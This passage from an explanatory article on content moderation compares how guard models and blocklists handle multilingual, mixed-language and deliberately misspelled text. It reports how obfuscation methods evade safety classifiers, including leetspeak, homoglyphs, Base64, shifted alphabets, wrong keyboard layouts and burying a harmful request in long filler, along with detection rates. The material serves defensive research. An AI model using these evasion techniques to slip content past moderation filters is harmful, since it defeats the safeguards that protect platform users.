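The right threshold also depends on the language. To check their translations, Chua and colleagues measured the embedding similarity between messages in Singlish, Singapore's everyday English, and translations that language professionals had approved. The average was 0.73 for Malay, 0.67 for Chinese and 0.31 for Tamil, so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected the average Tamil translation despite its approval. The comparison covered only 20 messages per language and one embedding model, but the gap is large. A filter may therefore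 need a different threshold for each language, in which case it would again depend on language identification.

*LionGuard 2* (2025) replaces the threshold with a small classifier trained on the embeddings. It reports higher F1 scores than commercial and open systems across 17 collections of English and Singaporean messages. This approach needs labelled examples, but far less computation than running a large language model on every message.

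### Tests of moderation systems

Most research on moderation still focuses on English and other widely used languages. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found fewer results for dialects and for mixed or transliterated text. Recent tests also mostly involve trained classifiers rather than blocklists, but they are relevant to an operator who hopes a classifier will cover languages missing from a blocklist.

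Chua and colleagues tested 13 systems on 1,341 Singlish messages and their Chinese, Malay and Tamil translations. Singlish itself mixes English with words from Malay, Tamil and the Chinese language Hokkien. These are some of the F1 scores, out of 100:

| System | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| Perspective | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 |
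| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |

An F1 of 0.6 means that AWS's product, with its default settings, caught about three of the roughly 1,000 unsafe Tamil messages. Some test messages came from a program that had searched for mistakes by four of the 13 systems, including AWS's. This puts those four at a disadvantage, but it doesn't explain why one of them did so much worse in Tamil than in Singlish on the same content.

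A filter that flagged every message would have had an F1 score of 86.7, higher than any system in the table, because 76.6% of the messages were unsafe. F1 also doesn't show how many harmless messages the better systems flagged.

Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, did count them. They trained a classifier on English hate speech and had it allow, flag or send to a reviewer 3,017 messages, each in three versions:

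| Version | Hateful messages allowed | Harmless messages flagged | All messages sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Tamil–English mix | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Tamil | 0.9% | 6.0% | 63.7% |

Switching from English to mixed-language text changed the classifier's decision for 26.5% of the messages. The classifier allowed less hate speech in mixed text, but largely because it was less certain and sent more messages to human reviewers. On a real platform, people who mix languages would wait for a reviewer about twice as often. A program generated the mixed versions, and the researchers discarded about a quarter as faulty, so results could differ for natural text.

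Mixing languages doesn't always make harmful messages harder to detect. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service for detecting fraud, bullying and similar harms on 2,332 invented cases. Its recall was 88.6% in English, 97.9% in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, and 97.6% in Ukrainian written in Latin letters. It caught all the harmful messages that mixed Ukrainian and English. But each of these groups had fewer than fifty harmful messages, all written by language models. Recall was only 68% on English messages from a model not used for the rest of the test, which suggests that the rest was too easy.

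Results for one kind of multilingual text don't carry over reliably to another. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 existing systems on requests that switch between languages and found F1 scores from 0.42 to 0.81. Qwen3Guard, which had the best average in the Singapore test, scored only 0.56. In the African-language test by Abdullahi and colleagues, seven of eight guard models, which are classifiers that check a chatbot's conversations, did worse than in English. The best of them fell from 97.3 to 78.3 when both the conversation and the safety rules were in an African language. The researchers had already discarded the poor translations, so garbled text is unlikely to explain much of the drop.

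Training a guard model on a language can remove most of the gap with English, but does not always do so. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a model trained on English and ten Indian languages, whose average F1 on users' messages was 0.891 in English and 0.879 in the others. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) covers 17 languages, but its model missed 22.2% of harmful chatbot replies in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English.

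Many of these tests use translations, which may be easier than what people actually write. According to *SingGuard* (2026), the guard model WildGuard scored 0.77 on a large set of parallel prompts in many languages but 0.55 on toxic prompts collected in several languages. Several systems had high precision on the second set only because they flagged so few prompts. An operator comparing products should therefore ask for recall and the false positive rate in each language, and try each product on messages from the site's own users.

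## Adding a trained classifier

A blocklist can't use the words around a disguised one, but a trained classifier can, because it learns a weight for every feature of a text. The features can be words, characters or pieces of words. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the program adds the weights of a message's words to a constant b:

P(forbidden) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁ + … + wₙ)).

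Suppose training produces b = −3 and weights of 3 for "viagra", 2 for "cheap", 1.5 for "buy", 1 for "prescription" and −2.5 for "doctor". Every other word, including any the program has never seen, has a weight of 0.

| Message | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Buy cheap viagra, no prescription | 4.5 | 99% |
| Buy cheap v1agra, no prescription | 1.5 | 82% |
| Try v1agra | −3 | 5% |
| My doctor prescribed viagra | −2.5 | 8% |

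With a threshold of 50%, the classifier catches the second message because its other words are suspicious. It also lets through the doctor's prescription, which all three filters in the first toy case flagged. It misses "Try v1agra" because nothing else in the message is suspicious.

Classifiers built on language models use the surrounding words to interpret each word. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) gives the example of "duck", which can stand in for a swear word but is harmless in "the duck is swimming".

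### Why misspelling still hurts

Most tokenisers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pairs of characters that occur together most often, so they split a rare spelling such as "pasw0rd" into short pieces, perhaps "pas", "w", "0" and "rd". The model was trained on thousands of sentences about accounts and logins that contain "password", but "rd" appeared in thousands of unrelated words, so that piece carries almost none of the same meaning.

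*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) shows the effect on a 613-character English passage. OpenAI's GPT-4o tokeniser split the original into 128 tokens. Replacing every letter with the one three places later in the alphabet raised the count to 294 and reduced the average token length from 4.8 characters to 2.1.

FastText, an older system, represents a word by averaging the embeddings of its character sequences. If each sequence is three characters long and the word's edges count as characters, "viagra" has six sequences. "V1agra" shares three of them and "vaigra" only two. Kurita and colleagues point out that swapping two letters also changes different sequences in each word, so a classifier can't easily learn one rule for all swaps.

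They measured the damage on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. A program scrambled letters, substituted homoglyphs or swapped in similarly spelled words wherever a comment contained a word from a list of 50,000 associated with abuse. It also repeated harmless phrases from the comment to dilute the abuse. This is the recall of three classifiers:

| Classifier | Original comments | Altered comments | Altered comments, after training on altered text |
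|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82% | 34% | 63% |
| FastText | 90% | 49% | 64% |
| BERT | 91% | 60% | 77% |

Nearly all of BERT's drop in recall came from the altered spelling. Repeating harmless phrases alone left its recall at 88%. Human readers were much less affected. In a separate check, they rated the original as more abusive than the altered version for only 14% of comments.

### Training on altered text

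Adding altered comments to the training data recovered about half of BERT's lost recall. On unaltered comments, recall fell by one percentage point, and precision, calculated from the published scores, fell from about 55% to 51%.

The test favoured this repair because the same program altered the training and test comments. Real senders can disguise other words and use other methods. Kurita and colleagues therefore also trained a model to restore altered words from their letters and the surrounding sentence. This model needs examples of each kind of alteration, but not a list of the words that senders will disguise. They built a classifier on it and trained both that classifier and BERT on altered text. Averaging the two outputs raised recall on altered comments to 80%.

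These models are several generations old, so the percentages are of historical interest. The underlying problem remains because current guard models still split text into tokens.

### Embeddings that follow spelling

Another repair is to give a misspelled word nearly the same embedding as the original. Bhalerao and colleagues, who designed the Alternating Characters Defense, tried this in 2022 with a method called Continuous Word2Vec, or CW2V:

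1. Group the vocabulary by edit distance and pick one word from each group. The researchers used about 385 of these index words.
2. Score each new word against every index word by dividing the length of the shorter word by the edit distance. Identical words score twice their length.
3. Multiply the list of scores by a table of learned weights to get the embedding.

A small neural network learns the weights by predicting the scores of nearby words in real posts, so the embedding also reflects how people use a word. With three index words, the scores in the second step look like this:

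| Word | Score against "pass" | Score against "word" | Score against "passport" |
|---|---|---|---|
| password | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| passwird | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| banana | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

"Passwird" keeps much the same pattern as "password", although the program has never seen it. In tests on words from Facebook posts, hitting a neighbouring key moved a word's CW2V embedding by only 1.5% of the average distance between two random words, compared with 23% for FastText. But when the researchers split dictionary words with spaces at random places, the average CW2V embedding of the pieces was as far from the original word's as a random word's would be.

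Stable embeddings didn't produce a better classifier. The paper's summary compares CW2V, whose AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.67 on altered posts, with methods that fell from 0.76 to 0.64, but only CW2V used the two character repairs in that comparison. With the same repairs, FastText fell from 0.763 to 0.723 and CW2V from 0.704 to 0.673, so FastText did better on both unaltered and altered posts. Training FastText on altered posts raised its AUC on them only from 0.635 to 0.649, far less than the character repairs did.

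Like edit distance, CW2V brings unrelated words closer together. The researchers count 26 dictionary entries one letter away from "like", including "bike" and "lime", and expect "probable" and "provable" to get almost the same scores.

### HiveTraceGuard-Pro and altered Russian

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tested their guard model on altered harmless messages as well as harmful ones. The model labels Russian and English chatbot requests as safe or unsafe. It is small, with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The team added altered copies of both harmless and harmful text to the training data, and these made up about 8% of the 464,092 examples.

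Altering harmless Russian requests made the model about two and a half times as likely to flag them wrongly. The researchers made altered copies of 450 harmless requests, many of them on sensitive subjects. The model flagged 5.3% of the originals and 13.9% of the altered copies (500 of 3,599). It flagged only 1.6% of all unaltered harmless requests (69 of 4,234), but the ninefold difference between 1.6% and 13.9% overstates the effect of the alterations because the two groups contain different requests.

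The results for each alteration are more useful than the average:

| Version of the request | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.3% | 4.1% | yes |
| All lower case | 3.3% | 4.6% | no |
| All capitals | 17.3% | 7.0% | no |
| Random capitals | 19.3% | 13.6% | yes |
| Symbols inserted | 8.4% | 9.9% | yes |
| Characters replaced with symbols | 12.7% | 12.2% | yes |
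| Russian in Latin letters | 13.1% | 8.1% | yes |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 26.2% | 12.5% | yes |
| Informal rewriting | 10.7% | 30.7% | no |

The model has no normaliser in front of it. An operator could reduce false alarms in the two rows with capitalization, without any training, by converting messages to lower case before they reach the model. These messages would then belong in the second row, where false alarms are lowest.

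Typing Russian with the wrong keyboard layout (English) turns "привет" ("hello") into "ghbdtn". People often do this by accident, so a false positive rate of 26.2% would affect many who weren't trying to evade the filter.

This alteration also shows how narrowly a classifier can learn. An earlier version of the model missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed this way, even though it had trained on a similar alteration. The training program had turned five Russian letters into punctuation marks, while the test program left them unchanged. After the team made both programs handle those letters the same way and adjusted the mix of altered examples, the model missed 12.5%. Oblakov and colleagues caution that the two versions differed in other ways, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. The new mapping may also be less realistic, because those five letters share keys with punctuation marks on a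 standard Russian keyboard.

Another early version provides more direct evidence. It missed 35.7% of these requests when the alteration was in its training data and 62.6% when it wasn't. It did well on text entirely in capitals, which was absent from training but resembles random capitals. It did worst on informal rewriting, which was also absent, though this may change the wording as well as the spelling. A classifier can therefore handle some alterations that weren't in its training data, but an operator has to test them to find out which ones.

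More training data didn't fix the false positives. The team tried six more rounds of data and one different training objective, but none reduced both false positives and misses on altered text. One round lowered the false positive rate for text typed in the wrong keyboard layout from 26.2% to 22.2%, but raised the miss rate for altered harmful requests from 9.7% to 11.6%.

Model size may be part of the reason. In the team's comparison of guard models, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard flagged 5% of the altered harmless requests and missed 15% of the harmful ones, while HiveTraceGuard-Pro got about 13% of each wrong. Qwen3Guard took 153 milliseconds per request, compared with 14 for HiveTraceGuard-Pro.

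### Unusual text that is harmless

One way to discourage a classifier from relying on odd spelling is to train it on pairs of messages that look alike but differ in intent. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard-NSFA*, did this for a guard model that protects AI agents, systems that can run programs and handle files, from requests to misuse them. Their list of risks includes harmless counterparts for many kinds of disguise:

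| Form | Harmless example |
|---|---|
| Digits among letters | What is the logistics status of order A7B3D? |
| Base64, a code that writes data as ordinary characters | A coded message that reads "Hello World" |
| Two languages in one sentence | Ayuda me a debug este code |
| Percent codes from web addresses | Why is a space encoded as %20 in URLs? |

The paired harmful messages use the same forms for requests such as breaking into an account. A classifier that learned to treat digits inside a word as unsafe would wrongly flag the order number, so training pushes it to classify messages by what the sender is asking for.

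The researchers produced these pairs in bulk by having 74 language models each write a risky message and a harmless one with similar surface features. Other models then labelled the messages independently, and the researchers discarded any whose labels disagreed. They didn't train a version without the pairs, so they couldn't measure whether pairing helped.

On the team's own test set, the largest model had a precision of 95.3% and a recall of 98.6%. Those figures and the number of messages imply a false positive rate of about 4%. On messages adapted from other researchers' security tests, recall was 97.6%, but the false positive rate works out at about 33%. The harmless messages in that set came from collections of attacks, so many of them probably resembled attacks more closely than everyday requests do. Even so, the model had not fully learned to separate a message's form from its intent.

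People can also have good reasons to disguise what they write. Bhalerao and colleagues acknowledge that some groups alter their spelling to protect themselves from surveillance in repressive countries.

### Disguise as evidence

The opposing view is that a disguise gives the sender away. Early spam filters relied on keywords, and spammers responded with "V1agra", "FREEE Offer" and "un$ubscribe", as MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) recalls. In August 2002 the programmer Paul Graham, in *A Plan for Spam*, proposed learning from past mail how likely each word was to come from spam, and combining the probabilities:

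P = p₁p₂…pₙ / (p₁p₂…pₙ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)).

Graham argued that spammers could get around any other barrier, but they still had to deliver their message. Disguising a word can make that message easier for a trained classifier to recognize, because patients and doctors rarely write "v1agra". Suppose that, in equal amounts of spam and ordinary mail, "viagra" appears in 95 spam messages and 5 ordinary ones, while "v1agra" appears in 99 spam messages and 1 ordinary one. The odds of spam are then 19 to 1 for the plain word and 99 to 1 for the disguised one.

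The filter can learn such signs without anyone choosing them. Graham noted that "FF0000", the web code for bright red, was a better indicator of spam than "cash". A year after the first essay, *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) reported that the filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. Spammers' software could misspell words or break them up, but it couldn't rewrite an advertisement so that it no longer sounded like one. According to Graham's *Plan for Spam FAQ*, padding the message with random words wouldn't help much either, because the filter counted only the fifteen most telling words.

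This worked partly because the filter kept letters and digits together, as Graham explains in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, so "v1agra" remained one token with its own record. The spelling also had to recur, as "V1agra" did in Hayes's collection, because a filter has no record of a new spelling.

### Counting characters per token

*Broken-Token* extends the idea to new spellings. A tokeniser cuts unfamiliar strings into short pieces, so the program divides the number of characters in a message by the number of tokens and flags the message if the result is too low. A language model has to tokenise every message anyway, so this adds negligible computation.

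Zychlinski and Kainan tested this on about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised copies of each, made using leetspeak, reversed text, Base64, binary code and the shifted alphabet. The best threshold ranged from 2.69 characters per token for the Qwen 3 tokeniser to 2.92 for GPT-4o's, and the method sorted 99.7% to 99.9% of all the texts correctly.

For each tokeniser, accuracy was identical on four of the five disguises. Since every test used the same ordinary prompts for comparison, this suggests that nearly all the mistakes in those four tests were ordinary prompts that the program flagged. If so, its false positive rate was between about 0.4% and 1.2%, or 4,000 to 12,000 false alarms per million ordinary messages.

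The disguises also covered the whole prompt, but most senders disguise only a word or two. If a message has 60 characters and 12 tokens, it averages 5 characters per token. Writing one word in leetspeak might add three tokens, which lowers the average only to 4, still well above any of the thresholds. To catch such messages, the researchers propose checking five tokens at a time, but they give only one example and no error rates.

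A short window is also more likely to flag innocent text. One typo barely changes the average of a long message but can account for most of a five-token window. Source code is full of brackets, operators and one-letter names, which often become separate tokens. The researchers did not specifically test misspelled text or code, so an operator would need to test the method on both before using it on a programming help forum.

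Ordinary Chinese and Arabic were hard to distinguish from disguised English because their averages overlapped. The researchers therefore added a second tokeniser, from the older model GPT-2, which covers little besides English. It needs six tokens for the three characters of "你好吗" ("how are you?"). Decoding each of those tokens separately gives a string longer than the original, so the program treats the text as non-Latin and doesn't apply the usual threshold. If any increase in length counted, an English message with one emoji would also be exempt, so the operator should require more than a tiny difference. Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test disguised Chinese or Arabic.

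An odd spelling is stronger evidence that a message is forbidden if it normalises to a blocklist entry. An order number and "v1agra" both mix letters with digits, for example, but only "v1agra" normalises to a listed word. Suppose 5,000 of a million messages are forbidden, and 20% of those contain an oddly spelled word, compared with 1% of permitted messages. Flagging every odd spelling would catch 1,000 forbidden messages but also flag 9,950 permitted ones, a precision of 9%. Now suppose the filter flags only odd spellings that normalise to a blocklist entry, and these appear in 10% of forbidden messages and one in 10,000 permitted ones. It would then flag 500 forbidden messages and about 100 permitted ones, a precision of 83%.

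### Combining the list and the classifier

An operator can flag a message if either the blocklist or the classifier flags it, or only if both do. Let r₁ and r₂ be their recalls and f₁ and f₂ their false positive rates. If their mistakes are independent, then

- either flags: recall is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), and the false positive rate is 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂);
- both must flag: recall is r₁r₂, and the false positive rate is f₁f₂.

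Suppose the list has 40% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, and the classifier has 80% and 1%. With 5,000 forbidden messages in a million, the results are:

| Rule | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | 2,000 | 995 | 67% |
| Classifier alone | 4,000 | 9,950 | 29% |
| Either flags | 4,400 | 10,935 | 29% |
| Both must flag | 1,600 | 10 | 99% |

The 99% is too optimistic because the two systems' mistakes aren't independent. Both can wrongly flag a harmless sentence that uses a listed word, as the false alarms in the Twitch audit suggest, and both can miss the same altered spelling. Sood and colleagues' combined system still showed the same pattern in practice, with higher recall when any method could flag a comment and higher precision when the methods had to agree.

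Running the list first can save computation, depending on which messages the classifier then has to check. If the list blocks its matches and the classifier checks everything else, the result is the same as "either flags", and the classifier still has to check 997,005 of the million messages in the example. If the classifier checks only the list's matches, the result is the same as "both must flag", and it checks 2,995 messages.

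In the second arrangement, the list can be much less strict. Suppose the operator adds normalisation and approximate matching, which raise the list's recall to 70% and its false positive rate to 5%. On its own, the list would produce 49,750 false alarms. When the classifier checks the list's 53,250 matches, the pair catches 2,800 forbidden messages with about 500 false alarms, a precision of 85%. The pair still misses any forbidden message that the list doesn't match.

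HiveTraceGuard-Pro takes a median of 14.3 milliseconds per message, so checking a million messages one at a time would take about four hours, and checking 53,250 would take 13 minutes. A 14-millisecond delay on a single chat message is too short to notice. Larger models are slower. The model in *SingGuard-NSFA* has a fast mode that takes 45 to 57 milliseconds and a slow mode that writes out its reasoning and takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds. *SingGuard-NSFA* suggests using the fast mode on all traffic and the slow mode on flagged messages. If the fast mode flagged as many messages as the classifier in the table (13,950), the slow mode would need 14 to 28 hours to process them on one machine.

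That second stage would be worth running mainly for its written reasoning, which a human reviewer may find useful. It won't remove many false alarms, because on the messages adapted from other researchers' tests, the largest model's precision rose from 84.7% in the fast mode to 85.8% in the slow one, while recall fell from 98.9% to 97.6%.

The rule can also differ between blocklist entries. The operator can block any message containing an exact match for a competitor's product name, but block one containing `gift` or `viagra` only if the classifier also flags it. If a message matches nothing on the list, the classifier can still flag it alone, perhaps with a higher threshold.

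Keeping a separate list also helps when the classifier fails. Without the list, an operator whose classifier server goes down has to let every message through or block them all. Oblakov and colleagues leave that choice to whoever runs the system. Their model can also fail on very long messages. In one trial, it passed a harmful request buried in about 80,000 tokens of filler, whereas a literal-string filter finds a listed word however much text surrounds it.
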